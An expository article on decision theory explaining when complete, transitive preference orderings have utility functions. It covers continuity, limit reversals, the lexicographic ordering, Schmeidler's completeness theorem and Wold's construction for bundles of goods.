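# Continuity of preferences and the existence of a utility function

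## Preference orderings and the numbers that represent them

A preference ordering ranks options from better to worse, possibly with ties. A utility function represents the ordering by assigning each option a number, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for tied ones. Economists and decision theorists usually work with the numbers because maximising a function is easier than searching through a ranking pair by pair. But the ranking comes first, and not every ranking has a utility function. One always exists when the set of options is finite. When options vary smoothly, as quantities of food or probabilities of winning do, the ranking has to satisfy a further condition. The usual one is continuity, which means roughly that a comparison that holds all the way along a sequence of options still holds at the limit.

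Treating the preference ranking as more basic than utility is fairly modern. Earlier economists mostly took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and inferred preferences from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early 1900s that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should stick to comparisons of better and worse. John Hicks and Roy Allen developed this idea further in 1934. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023), Osborne and Rubinstein trace the formal notion of a preference relation to Ragnar Frisch in 1926, and the first analysis of when numbers can represent such a relation to Herman Wold in 1943.

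### What counts as a preference ordering

Osborne and Rubinstein picture preferences as answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the agent (whoever does the ranking) ticks one of three boxes: x is better, y is better, or the two are equally good. A single relation can encode all the answers. Write x ≽ y, "x is at least as good as y", when the agent either prefers x or regards the two as equal. The other notions follow from it:

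- Strict preference, x ≻ y: x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- Indifference, x ∼ y: both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold.

The relation ≽ is a preference ordering if it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two alternatives, so for any x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

The proofs below often use the fact that if x ≽ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. Transitivity gives x ≽ z. If z ≽ x also held, then z ≽ x and x ≽ y would give z ≽ y, which contradicts y ≻ z.

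Real people's preferences may not be complete or transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates incompleteness with someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. This differs from indifference, which would be a definite answer. Its classic case against transitivity is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, in which the first has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the one before. A drinker who dislikes sweet coffee can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she ranks them as equal, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

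People also violate transitivity in surveys. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 questions comparing nine holiday packages. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had responded, and only 15% of them never violated transitivity. Nine packages make 84 sets of three, and the median respondent was inconsistent over 6 of them. Some of this inconsistency comes from the wording. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order, and a quarter of respondents were inconsistent over a set of three that included both. The results are evidence against transitivity as a description of how people answer long questionnaires. They don't affect the theorems below, which concern what follows when a ranking is complete and transitive.

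### Utility functions, and how little they say

A function u that gives every option a real number is a utility function for the ordering if, for all x and y,

u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

Suppose an agent choosing among four dinners likes curry (a) best, is indifferent between pizza (b) and pasta (c), and likes salad (d) least, so a ≻ b ∼ c ≻ d. Osborne and Rubinstein represent an ordering of this form with the numbers u(a) = 5, u(b) = u(c) = −1 and u(d) = −17. These numbers are deliberately arbitrary, and any others in the same order would represent the preferences equally well.

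If u is a utility function and f is strictly increasing, meaning that it always gives a larger output for a larger input, then f(u) is also a utility function for the same preferences. This is because f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), which is exactly when x ≽ y. For example, tripling the numbers 5, −1, −1 and −17 and subtracting 7 gives 8, −10, −10 and −58, which preserves the ranking. Squaring them gives 25, 1, 1 and 289, which moves salad to the top, because squaring is not strictly increasing when negative numbers are included.

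Utility in this sense is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers has meaning. So we can't infer that the agent cares more about avoiding salad than about getting curry just because u(b) is 16 above u(d) and u(a) is only 6 above u(b). Temperature in degrees is a cardinal scale, on which it also makes sense to call one difference twice as large as another.

A relation can have a utility function, even an ordinal one, only if it is complete and transitive. Suppose u represents ≽. Of any two real numbers, at least one is greater than or equal to the other, so ≽ must be complete. If u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), then u(x) ≥ u(z), so ≽ must also be transitive. The coffee drinker's preferences therefore have no utility function. Since she is indifferent between neighbouring cups, all 1,000 would need the same utility, but since she prefers the first cup to the last, the first would need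 a higher utility.

Completeness and transitivity are therefore necessary for a utility function. Whether they are also enough depends on how many options there are.

### Finitely many options: counting

When the set of options is finite, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function, which we can construct by counting. Let u(x) be the number of options that are no better than x, including x itself. In the dinner example, only salad is no better than salad, so u(d) = 1. Pizza, pasta and salad are no better than pizza, so u(b) = 3, and the same goes for pasta. All four dinners are no better than curry, so u(a) = 4.

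To see that this always works, suppose that x ≽ y. By transitivity, any option no better than y is also no better than x, so the count u(x) is at least as large as u(y). If x ≻ y, the count for x also includes x itself, which the count for y excludes because x is better than y, so u(x) > u(y). Conversely, suppose that u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≽ y failed, completeness would give y ≻ x, and then u(y) > u(x), a contradiction.

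Osborne and Rubinstein use a slightly different construction, which removes the worst options and gives them 1, then removes the worst of what remains and gives them 2, and so on. The dinners would get 3, 2, 2 and 1. They apply it to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a customer who prefers any seat further back and, within a row, any seat further left. The formula 50r − c + 1, where r is the row counted from the front and c the column counted from the left, gives the 2,000 seats the utilities 1 to 2,000 in exactly her order. When the number of options is finite, a utility function can represent preferences that give one criterion absolute priority over another.

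### Countably many options: weighing

Counting can fail when there are infinitely many options. If the options are the integers and larger is better, then for each option there are infinitely many that are no better, so every count is infinite.

The remedy is to give the options weights small enough to have a finite sum. This requires the set of options to be countable, which means that its members can be written in a list x₁, x₂, x₃, …, possibly endless, in which each member has a finite position. The whole numbers are countable (0, 1, −1, 2, −2, …), and so are the fractions. The list need not follow the agent's ranking, and often it can't. If the option in position n has weight 2⁻ⁿ, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their total is at most 1. We can then define u(x) as the sum of the weights of all the options strictly worse than x.

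The proof resembles the finite one. If x ≽ y, then every option strictly worse than y is strictly worse than x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≻ y, the sum for x also includes the weight of y, which the sum for y leaves out, so u(x) exceeds u(y) by at least 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the position of y. This difference is tiny when k is large, but for an ordinal utility it only has to be positive. The converse follows from completeness, as before.

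Voorneveld and Weibull (2016), in *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, use the same device, except that they add up the weights of the options weakly worse than x, so each option's own weight counts too. Either version represents the ordering. With the dinners in the order a, b, c, d, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the sums over strictly worse options join the earlier utilities like this:

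| Dinner | Osborne and Rubinstein's numbers | Tripled, minus 7 | Count of options no better | Sum of weights of worse options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (curry) | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7/16 |
| b (pizza) | −1 | −10 | 3 | 1/16 |
| c (pasta) | −1 | −10 | 3 | 1/16 |
| d (salad) | −17 | −58 | 1 | 0 |

An exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein is a better test of the method. The options are the positive whole numbers. Every even number is better than every odd number, and among numbers of the same kind larger is better. From worst to best, the ranking is therefore 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on through all the odd numbers, followed by 2, 4, 6 and so on. No utility function with whole-number values can represent this, because infinitely many options rank strictly between 1 and 2, and only finitely many whole numbers fit between u(1) and u(2). The weights do give a representation. With the options listed in their natural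 order, u(1) = 0, u(3) = 1/2, u(5) = 5/8 and u(7) = 21/32, and the utilities of the odd numbers approach 2/3 without reaching it. The utility of 2 is the total weight of all the odd numbers, which is exactly 2/3. Then u(4) = 11/12, and the utilities of the even numbers approach 1.

In the lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean proves the same theorem by going down the list of options and assigning each a number in turn. Each number ranks the new option correctly against the earlier ones, and a suitable number always exists because there is another real number between any two different real numbers. Dean ends the proof by asking students why it doesn't work if the options are uncountable.

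### Where the construction fails

Suppose the options are all the real numbers from 0 to 1, a continuum. Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an endless one, contains them all. Dean's procedure assigns a number to each option when it reaches that option in the list, so it never reaches most of the continuum.

Choosing different weights doesn't help. Suppose the weights add up to at most 1. Then for each n, at most n options can have a weight of 1/n or more. Every positive weight is at least 1/n for some n, so we can list all the options with positive weight by going through these finite groups in turn. The continuum can't be listed, so all but countably many of its options must have weight zero. But the proof used the weight of y to make u(x) greater than u(y). If y has weight zero, and so does everything that ties with y or lies between y and x, then u(x) = u(y) even though x ≻ y.

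That construction fails, but a utility function may still exist. If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and larger is better, u(x) = x is a utility function. The weights also work if only the fractions receive them and u(x) is the total weight of the fractions strictly below x. Whenever x is larger than y, some fraction lies strictly between them, and its weight counts toward u(x) but not u(y). This function jumps at every fraction strictly between 0 and 1, but it ranks every pair correctly.

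Voorneveld and Weibull extend utilities from a suitable countable subset of the options to the whole set, and their method works whenever the ordering has a utility function. But completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that a suitable subset exists, and some orderings on a continuum have no utility function at all. Guaranteeing one requires a further assumption. The fractions in the example were useful because there is always one close by, which suggests an assumption about how the ranking treats options that are close together.

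### Limits, connected sets and lotteries

A sequence of options x₁, x₂, x₃, … converges to an option x, its limit, if for every positive distance, all the terms from some point on lie within that distance of x. The amounts 1 + 1/n litres of milk (2 litres, 1.5 litres, 1.33 litres and so on) converge to 1 litre. After the hundredth term, every amount is within 0.01 litres of the limit. No term is exactly 1 litre, which shows that a limit can have a property that every term lacks. A ranking that depends on such a property may change abruptly at the limit.

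A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included, form a closed set. Without the endpoints, the set is not closed, because it contains 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … but not their limit, 0. A set is open if each member has some margin around it, however thin, that lies wholly inside the set. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form an open set. Even 0.01 has a margin of 0.005 on either side. A set is open exactly when the options outside it form a closed set. A set can also be neither open nor closed, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with 0 included and 1 left out.

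A set of options is open if, for each member, all options close enough to it are also members. Whether a set is open therefore depends on which options exist. Suppose the only options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the numbers from 2 to 3. The lower block is open, even at its endpoint 1, because the numbers just above 1 are not options. The upper block is open for the same reason. A set of options is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty open parts with no member in common. This set splits into its two blocks, so it is not connected. The set of numbers from 0 to 1 is connected. If it is split at 0.5, for example, the part containing 0.5 is not open, because the other part has members arbitrarily close to 0.5.

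Finally, options can involve chance. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, defines a lottery over a set of outcomes as a function that gives each outcome a probability between 0 and 1, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A 30% chance of curry and a 70% chance of salad is a lottery, and so is curry for certain. Lotteries can converge too. For example, a 1/n chance of salad, with curry otherwise, converges to curry for certain as n grows. Even with only curry and salad on the menu, there is a continuum of lotteries, because each probability of curry from 0 to 1 gives a different one. The finite theorem therefore covers the agent's ranking of the two dinners but not her ranking of the lotteries between them.

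## Continuity and the limit-reversal test

Suppose one sequence of options x₁, x₂, x₃, … converges to x and another, y₁, y₂, y₃, …, converges to y. A preference ordering is continuous if x ≽ y whenever xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green define continuity this way in their graduate textbook *Microeconomic Theory* (1995).

A preference ordering is complete, so x ≽ y can fail only if y ≻ x. An ordering is therefore discontinuous exactly when there are sequences xₙ → x and yₙ → y with xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n but y ≻ x. Such a pair of sequences is called a limit reversal, and the limit-reversal test is the search for one.

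Continuity allows a strict preference to become indifference at the limit. Someone who likes milk prefers 1 + 1/n litres to 1 litre for every n, but at the limit she is comparing 1 litre with 1 litre, so she is indifferent. Continuity rules out only a limit reversal, in which the preference at the limit is strict and in the opposite direction.

### Equivalent forms of the definition

A metric space is a set of options with a distance between any two of them. The distance is zero only between an option and itself, it is the same in both directions, and it is never greater than the total distance through a third option. For metric spaces, Dean also defines continuity without sequences. If x ≻ y, there must be some ε > 0 such that every option within ε of x is better than every option within ε of y. This means that small enough changes to both options don't change a strict preference between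 them.

The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose x ≻ y but no margin preserves this preference. Then for each n there is an xₙ within 1/n of x and a yₙ within 1/n of y with yₙ ≽ xₙ. These sequences converge to x and y, so they form a limit reversal. Conversely, the terms of a limit reversal eventually lie within any given margin of their limits, so no margin preserves the strict preference between those limits.

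Continuity can also be defined using contour sets. The upper contour set of x contains every option at least as good as x, and the lower contour set contains every option that x is at least as good as. The strict upper and lower contour sets exclude ties with x. Border (2019) proves in *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand* that a preference ordering on a metric space is continuous exactly when all its upper and lower contour sets are closed.

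The sequence definition of continuity implies that upper contour sets are closed. If z₁, z₂, z₃, … all belong to the upper contour set of x and converge to z, then zₙ ≽ x for every n. Applying continuity to this sequence and the constant sequence x, x, x, … gives z ≽ x, so z belongs to the set too. The same argument works for lower contour sets.

For the converse, suppose that all the upper and lower contour sets are closed. By completeness, the options outside the upper contour set of x are exactly those worse than x, so these form an open set. Likewise, the options better than x form an open set. Now suppose there were a limit reversal, with xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n but y ≻ x.

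- Since y is better than x and yₙ converges to y, yₙ ≻ x for all large enough n. Since x is worse than y and xₙ converges to x, y ≻ xₙ for all large enough n.
- Pick one position N at which both hold. Then x_N ≽ y_N ≻ x, so x_N ≻ x, and therefore y ≻ x_N ≻ x. The option x_N lies strictly between the two limits.
- Keep x_N fixed. The options better than x_N form an open set containing y, so yₙ ≻ x_N for all large enough n. The options worse than x_N form an open set containing x, so x_N ≻ xₙ for all large enough n.
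- Hence yₙ ≻ xₙ for all large enough n, which contradicts xₙ ≽ yₙ.

If an ordering has any limit reversal, one of its contour sets is not closed, so it also has a limit reversal in which one of the two sequences is constant. When we look for a discontinuity, we therefore only need to consider cases where one option is fixed and the other varies.

### The test on the lexicographic ordering

In practice the test has five steps.

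1. Fix the set of options and decide which sequences count as converging.
2. Look in the ranking rule for an exact tie or a threshold, where a tiny change brings a different part of the rule into play.
3. Choose a sequence that approaches the tie or threshold from one side, without reaching it.
4. Choose a fixed comparison option that beats every term of the sequence, or that every term beats.
5. Compare the limit with the same option. If the strict preference now runs the other way, the ordering is not continuous.

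The standard example of a preference that is not continuous is the lexicographic ordering of the plane, which ranks points as a dictionary ranks words: (a, b) ≽ (c, d) if a > c, or if a = c and b ≥ d. A sequence of points converges when both coordinates do. The second coordinate matters only when the first coordinates are equal, so we look for a reversal where two sequences have limits with the same first coordinate.

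The points (1/n, 0) approach (0, 0) from the right as n grows. Since 1/n is greater than 0, (1/n, 0) ≻ (0, 1) however large n is. But the limit (0, 0) has the same first coordinate as (0, 1) and a smaller second coordinate, so (0, 1) ≻ (0, 0), which is a limit reversal. The upper contour set of (0, 1) consists of everything to the right of the vertical axis, together with the part of the axis from (0, 1) upwards, so it contains every point (1/n, 0) but not their limit.

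Whether the ranking reverses at the limit depends on the direction of approach. The points (−1/n, 0) converge to the same limit, (0, 0), from the left, but they are all ranked below (0, 1), and the limit is too, so there is no reversal.

This ordering is discontinuous only where the first coordinates tie. If a > c, then (a, b) is still preferred to (c, d) after any change that moves each first coordinate by less than half the gap between them. One of the two main ideas in Goswami, Mitra and Sen's *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) is a condition based on this property, which they call mild continuity. It requires that when two options differ on every attribute, a strict preference between them still holds after small changes to either.

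The lexicographic ordering of the plane also has no utility function, but that needs a separate proof, because a limit reversal doesn't by itself rule one out. Dean's other example of a discontinuous ordering is *The Price Is Right*, a television game show in which contestants guess the price of a product and the highest guess that doesn't exceed the price wins. Suppose the price is $700. Higher guesses are better up to $700, and all guesses above $700 are equally bad and worse than any guess of $700 or less. If fractions of a cent are allowed, every guess of 700 + 1/n dollars loses to a guess of $500, but the limit of these guesses, $700, beats $500. The ordering is therefore discontinuous, but it has a utility function, which gives each guess up to $700 its own amount and every higher guess −1.

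### An ordering that passes

Now suppose an agent ranks bundles of two goods, in non-negative quantities x₁ and x₂, by the product x₁x₂. A reversal would be most likely where one quantity reaches zero, since the other quantity then stops mattering. For every n, the agent prefers (1/n, 5), whose product is 5/n, to (0, 7), whose product is 0. The limit (0, 5) also has product 0, so the agent is indifferent between it and (0, 7), and there is no reversal.

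The continuity of the product function settles the matter, which one failed attempt cannot do. A function u is continuous if u(xₙ) converges to u(x) whenever xₙ converges to x. The product is continuous because, when two sequences of numbers converge, their products converge to the product of the limits.

An ordering with a continuous utility function u cannot have a limit reversal. Suppose it did, with xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n but y ≻ x. Then g = u(y) − u(x) is positive. Because u is continuous, u(xₙ) is below u(x) + g/2 and u(yₙ) is above u(y) − g/2 for all large enough n. These two bounds are equal, so u(yₙ) > u(xₙ), which contradicts xₙ ≽ yₙ.

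Border calls this result "almost trivial". Proving the converse, that a continuous ordering can be represented by a continuous utility function, takes much more work and further assumptions about the set of options.

An ordering is continuous if at least one continuous utility function represents it, even if other utility functions for the same ordering have jumps. For example, the weights in the previous section gave a utility function for the numbers from 0 to 1 that jumps at every fraction strictly between 0 and 1. It represents the ordering "larger is better", which the continuous function u(x) = x also represents. By contrast, every utility function for the guesses in *The Price Is Right* is discontinuous, because the ordering itself has a limit reversal.

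### Why a failed search proves nothing

Continuity is a claim about every pair of converging sequences. One limit reversal refutes it, but a search that finds none may have looked at the wrong sequences. Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, discuss a function that Genocchi and Peano published in 1884, for which even a very thorough search fails. Rank the points of the plane by

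u(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁x₂² / (x₁² + x₂⁴),

with u(0, 0) = 0. Away from the origin the denominator is positive and the function is continuous, so the origin is the only suspect. Approach it along the diagonal, through the points (1/n, 1/n). The utility is about 0.198 when n is 10 and 0.020 when n is 100, and it tends to 0, which is the utility of the origin. Every other straight line gives the same result. At the point (at, bt), with a not zero, the utility is 2ab²t / (a² + b⁴t²), which shrinks to 0 as t does. On the vertical axis it is 0 throughout. Someone who held the comparison option fixed and checked every straight line in the plane would find no reversal.

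But the utility is 1 at every point (1/n², 1/n), and these points lie on a parabola. The point (2, 1) has utility 4/5. So every point in the sequence is better than (2, 1), while the sequence's limit, the origin, is worse.

Checking continuity along a limited set of paths is sometimes enough, but this has to be proved. Uyanik and Khan recount Arthur Rosenthal's 1955 result that a function on the plane is continuous if it is continuous along every smooth curve that gives one coordinate as a function of the other. They also prove that straight lines are enough for a quasi-concave function if its domain is convex and either open or bounded by finitely many flat faces. A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points, and a function is quasi-concave if, for every number, the points where the function is at least that number form a convex set. The product x₁x₂ on non-negative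 quantities meets these conditions, but the Genocchi–Peano function does not because it is not quasi-concave.

### The choice of convergence

The verdict also depends on the distance chosen in the first step of the test. On the plane, the usual distances, such as straight-line distance and distance along a grid of streets, give the same convergent sequences and therefore the same verdict on every ordering. More unusual distances can change the verdict. If any two different points are at distance 1, a sequence converges only if it is eventually constant. The points (1/n, 0) then stay at distance 1 from (0, 0) instead of converging to it, and every ordering passes the test, including the lexicographic one.

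Changing the set of options can have the same effect. If the first coordinate must be a whole number, the lexicographic ordering is continuous under ordinary distance, because the first coordinates in a converging sequence eventually stop changing. When there are finitely many options, as with the 2,000 cinema seats, every ordering is continuous.

Reasonable notions of convergence can also give different results. Suppose we rank endless streams of non-negative yearly payments by their total, which we assume is finite. Let the nth stream pay 1 only in year n. Each of these streams has total 1, so each ranks above a fixed stream that pays 1/2 in the first year and nothing afterwards. If streams converge when the payment in each year converges, the limit is the stream that never pays anything, because the payment in any given year is eventually 0. That limit ranks below the fixed stream, which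 is a limit reversal.

Now let the distance between two streams be the sum of their absolute yearly differences. Each of the streams that pay 1 is at distance 1 from the stream that pays nothing, so they no longer converge to it. Under this distance the ranking by totals is continuous, because two totals can't differ by more than the distance between the streams. The appropriate notion of convergence depends on whether a payment pushed ever further into the future should count as close to no payment.

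A topology specifies which sets of options count as open, and it need not come from a distance. According to Uyanik and Khan, the economist Gérard Debreu called a topology natural for an ordering if it makes the ordering's contour sets closed. Such a topology always exists, so the claim that an agent's preferences are continuous is informative only if we choose the topology, and with it the notion of convergence, on other grounds.

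### Spaces in which sequences are not enough

In a topological space without a distance, a sequence converges to x if every open set containing x contains all but finitely many terms of the sequence. *Countability conditions in locally solid convergence spaces* (2025) calls a space "sequential" if every set that contains the limits of all its convergent sequences is closed. Every metric space is sequential, but some other spaces are not, and in those the limit-reversal test can miss a discontinuity.

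For example, take the real numbers and count a set as open if it is empty or leaves out only countably many numbers. If infinitely many terms of a sequence differ from x, removing those terms from the real numbers leaves an open set that contains x but none of them, so the sequence does not converge to x. Only sequences that are eventually constant therefore converge, and no ordering has a limit reversal. Yet under "larger is better", the set of numbers at least as good as 4 is not closed, because its complement, the numbers below 4, leaves out uncountably many numbers and so is not open.

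*Testing hypotheses generated by constraints* (2025) solves this problem in an appendix by replacing sequences with nets. The terms of a net carry labels that need not form a single list 1, 2, 3, …, as long as any two labels have a common later one. In any topology, a set is closed exactly when it contains all the limits of nets in it. In the example, every open set that contains 5 also contains a number below 4, because it leaves out only countably many numbers. We can form a net by picking one such number from each of these open sets and labeling it with that set, with smaller sets counting as later. The net converges to 5 because, for any open set around 5, all the picks from that label on lie inside it. Every pick is worse than 4, but the limit is better than 4. Sequences are enough for quantities of goods and for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, because these have ordinary distances.

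### What changes without completeness

The proofs so far relied on completeness. Suppose now that ≽ is only transitive and reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself). Then x ≽ y can fail at the limit either because y is better or because the agent can't compare x and y. Only the first case is a limit reversal.

In the Pareto ordering of the plane, (a, b) ≽ (c, d) exactly when a ≥ c and b ≥ d, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are not comparable. This relation satisfies the sequence definition, since the inequalities a ≥ c and b ≥ d still hold in the limit. But it fails Dean's definition because (1, 0) is better than (0, 0), while (1, −1/n) is not comparable with (0, 0) for any n, so an arbitrarily small change can remove the preference.

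A stricter version has the opposite problem. Let one point be better than another when both its coordinates are higher, and let different points otherwise be incomparable. Small enough changes to the points preserve any strict preference. But (1, 1/n) is better than (0, 0) for every n, while the limit (1, 0) is incomparable to (0, 0). The sequence definition therefore fails even though no limit reversal occurs.

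When a relation is incomplete, closed contour sets also no longer guarantee that the sequence definition holds. Suppose the only comparisons between different points of the plane are that (1/n, 1) is better than (1/n, 0), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This relation is transitive, and every contour set is closed because it contains at most two points. But the sequences converge to (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are not comparable, so the relation violates the sequence definition. Uyanik and Khan point out that the sequence definition implies closed contour sets for any relation, but the converse needs extra assumptions when the relation is incomplete or intransitive.

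### Schmeidler's theorem

One response would be to require both that the upper and lower contour sets are closed and that the strict contour sets are open. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that if the set of options is connected, a reflexive and transitive relation that meets both requirements must be complete, provided it is non-trivial, meaning that at least one option is strictly better than another.

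Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, separate two kinds of reasoning in the proof. Transitivity shows that certain combinations of closed contour sets equal combinations of open ones, so the resulting sets are both closed and open. Connectedness then implies that any such set is empty or the whole space, since otherwise it and its complement would split the space into two open parts.

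If x ≻ y, then every option is better than y or worse than x. The set of options z with z ≻ y or x ≻ z is open. It equals the set of options with z ≽ y or x ≽ z, which is closed. The two sets are equal because if z ≽ y but z is not better than y, then y ≽ z, and x ≻ y ≽ z gives x ≻ z. The case x ≽ z is similar. The set contains x, so it is not empty, and since the space is connected, it must be the whole space.

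Now suppose two options v and w were incomparable. By what we have just proved, v is better than y or worse than x. Say v ≻ y. Then the same result, applied to the pair v ≻ y, implies that w is better than y or worse than v. Since v and w are incomparable, w ≻ y. The set of options worse than both v and w is open and contains y. It is also closed, because it equals the set of options z with v ≽ z and w ≽ z. If such a z were not worse than v, then z ≽ v, and w ≽ z ≽ v would make v and w comparable. The same argument with v and w exchanged shows that z is worse than w. So this set too must be the whole space. But v is not worse than itself, which is a contradiction. If v is worse than x instead, the same argument works with "better" and "worse" exchanged.

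The theorem requires at least one strict preference. If every option is comparable only with itself, each weak contour set is a single point and each strict one is empty, so the conditions on contour sets hold even though the relation is incomplete. The theorem also requires the set of options to be connected. If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, with larger numbers better within each interval and no comparisons between the intervals, the contour sets meet the theorem's conditions but the relation is incomplete.

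The Pareto ordering had to fail one of the conditions because the plane is connected and the ordering is non-trivial and incomplete. *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (Khan and Uyanık, 2018) reports a related result by Georgios Gerasimou. On a connected space, any incomplete, non-trivial and transitive relation with closed contour sets is fragile, meaning that some strict preference has incomparable pairs arbitrarily close to it. Gerasimou considers this a defect, arguing that marginal changes should not make strictly ranked alternatives incomparable.

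That objection is not convincing for the Pareto ordering. The point (1, 0) beats (0, 0), but their second coordinates are tied, so lowering that of (1, 0) even slightly makes the criteria conflict. In *Connected Incomplete Preferences*, Gorno and Rivello (2020) call an incomplete relation continuous if its upper and lower contour sets are closed. They don't require the strict contour sets to be open, so their definition admits the Pareto ordering. Schmeidler's theorem is better evidence that open strict contour sets are a strong assumption about incomplete preferences than that a rational agent must be able to compare everything. Schmeidler himself remarked that topological conditions, assumed for mathematical convenience, can have restrictive consequences.

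Khan and Uyanık prove a converse of the theorem. If every non-trivial transitive relation that meets the conditions on contour sets is complete, the space must be connected. They also show that such a relation is complete even on a disconnected space if the agent has a strict preference within each connected piece and makes at least one comparison between any two pieces. In the example with two blocks, an agent who also ranked 3 above 0 would have to rank every number in one block against every number in the other, or violate transitivity or one of the conditions on contour sets.

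Their version requires only that indifference is transitive and that replacing an option with an equally good one preserves strict preferences. If the set of options has one or two connected pieces, full transitivity and completeness follow, but with three pieces transitivity may fail. Khan and Uyanık take the open intervals from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, and let larger numbers be better within each. The middle interval beats the lowest, the highest beats the middle, and the lowest beats the highest. This relation is complete and its contour sets have the required properties, but it is cyclic and therefore not transitive.

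One can always satisfy the conditions on contour sets by changing the topology, but the change can disconnect the space. Giarlotta and Watson restate Schmeidler's theorem in these terms, using the topology generated by the relation's own contour sets. If that topology is connected and the relation is non-trivial, the relation is complete. For the Pareto ordering, this topology makes every single point an open set. To see this for the origin, take the set of points better than (−1, 0) and the set of points better than (0, −1). Both must be open, and they overlap in exactly the points with no negative coordinate. Similarly, the sets of points worse than (1, 0) and worse than (0, 1) are open and overlap in exactly the points with no positive coordinate. The origin is the only point in all four sets, and the overlap of finitely many open sets is open, so the origin alone is an open set. The same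 argument applies to every other point. Under this topology, a sequence converges only if it is eventually constant.

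## How continuity produces a utility function

Only a continuous ordering can have a continuous utility function. Economists mostly rely on the converse, that a continuous ordering has a utility function. For bundles of goods, the converse has a short proof that goes back to Herman Wold's 1943 work.

### Measuring bundles along the diagonal

Let the options be bundles (x₁, x₂) of non-negative quantities of two goods, with distance between bundles measured in the ordinary way. Suppose the agent's preference ordering is continuous and monotone, meaning that a bundle with more of both goods is better. Wold compared every bundle with the balanced bundles (a, a), which lie on the diagonal of the plane.

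A bundle x with at least as much of each good as y is then at least as good as y. Adding 1/n of a unit of each good to x gives a bundle with more of both goods than y, so it is better than y. As n grows, these bundles converge to x, so continuity gives x ≽ y.

Now fix a bundle x. Let B be the set of numbers a for which (a, a) ≽ x, and let W be the set of numbers a for which x ≽ (a, a).

- **Monotonicity:** neither set is empty. The number 0 is in W, because x has at least as much of each good as (0, 0), and the larger of x's two quantities is in B.
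- **Completeness:** every a from 0 upwards is in B or W.
- **Continuity:** both sets are closed. If (aₙ, aₙ) ≽ x for every n and aₙ converges to a, then (a, a) ≽ x, and similarly for W.
- **Connectedness:** B and W overlap. If they did not, each would be the complement of a closed set and therefore open, and together they would split the numbers from 0 upwards into two open parts. So some a is in both sets, and (a, a) ∼ x.
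- **Monotonicity again:** there is only one such a, because a larger balanced bundle is always strictly better than a smaller one.

Let u(x) be this a. By transitivity, x ≽ y exactly when (u(x), u(x)) ≽ (u(y), u(y)), and by monotonicity this holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). So u is a utility function.

The utility function u is also continuous. The bundles with utility at least c are those at least as good as (c, c), and the bundles with utility at most c are those no better than (c, c). Both sets are closed, so their complements, the bundles with utility below c and those with utility above c, are open. Therefore, if xₙ converges to x, u(xₙ) converges to u(x).

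Suppose the agent ranks bundles by the product x₁x₂. The bundles (8, 2) and (4, 4) both have product 16, so the utility of (8, 2) is 4. In general, u(x) is the square root of x₁x₂. An agent who ranks bundles by total quantity would be indifferent between (8, 2) and (5, 5), so (8, 2) would have utility 5. For an agent who ranks bundles by the smaller of the two quantities, (8, 2) would have utility 2.

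We can find a bundle's utility without a formula by asking the agent to compare it with balanced bundles. Take (9, 1), whose utility must lie between 0 and 9. The agent who ranks by products prefers (4.5, 4.5), whose product is 20.25, to (9, 1), so the utility is below 4.5. She prefers (9, 1) to (2.25, 2.25), so it is above 2.25. Two more halvings put it between about 2.81 and 3.38, and further halvings narrow the interval toward 3. The balanced bundles at the lower bounds are no better than (9, 1), and those at the upper bounds are at least as good. Both sequences of bundles converge to (3, 3), so by continuity she is indifferent between (3, 3) and (9, 1).

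The construction needs connectedness so that the diagonal has no gaps. If quantities had to be rational numbers, the ranking by products would still be continuous, but (2, 1) would have no balanced equivalent, since its product is 2 and the square root of 2 is irrational. The construction needs monotonicity so that the diagonal contains a bundle at least as good as any given bundle and one at least as bad. An agent whose ideal bundle is (3, 5), and who ranks all others by how close they are to it, considers every balanced bundle worse than (3, 5). Both rankings still have a utility function (the product in the first case, minus the distance in the second), but this construction does not produce it.

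### The step that fails for the lexicographic ordering

The construction fails for the lexicographic ordering, in which the second good matters only when the quantities of the first are equal, because no balanced bundle (a, a) is indifferent to (2, 1). If a is below 2, (2, 1) is preferred because it has more of the first good. If a is exactly 2, the first quantities are equal and (2, 2) is preferred because it has more of the second good. If a is above 2, (a, a) is preferred because it has more of the first good.

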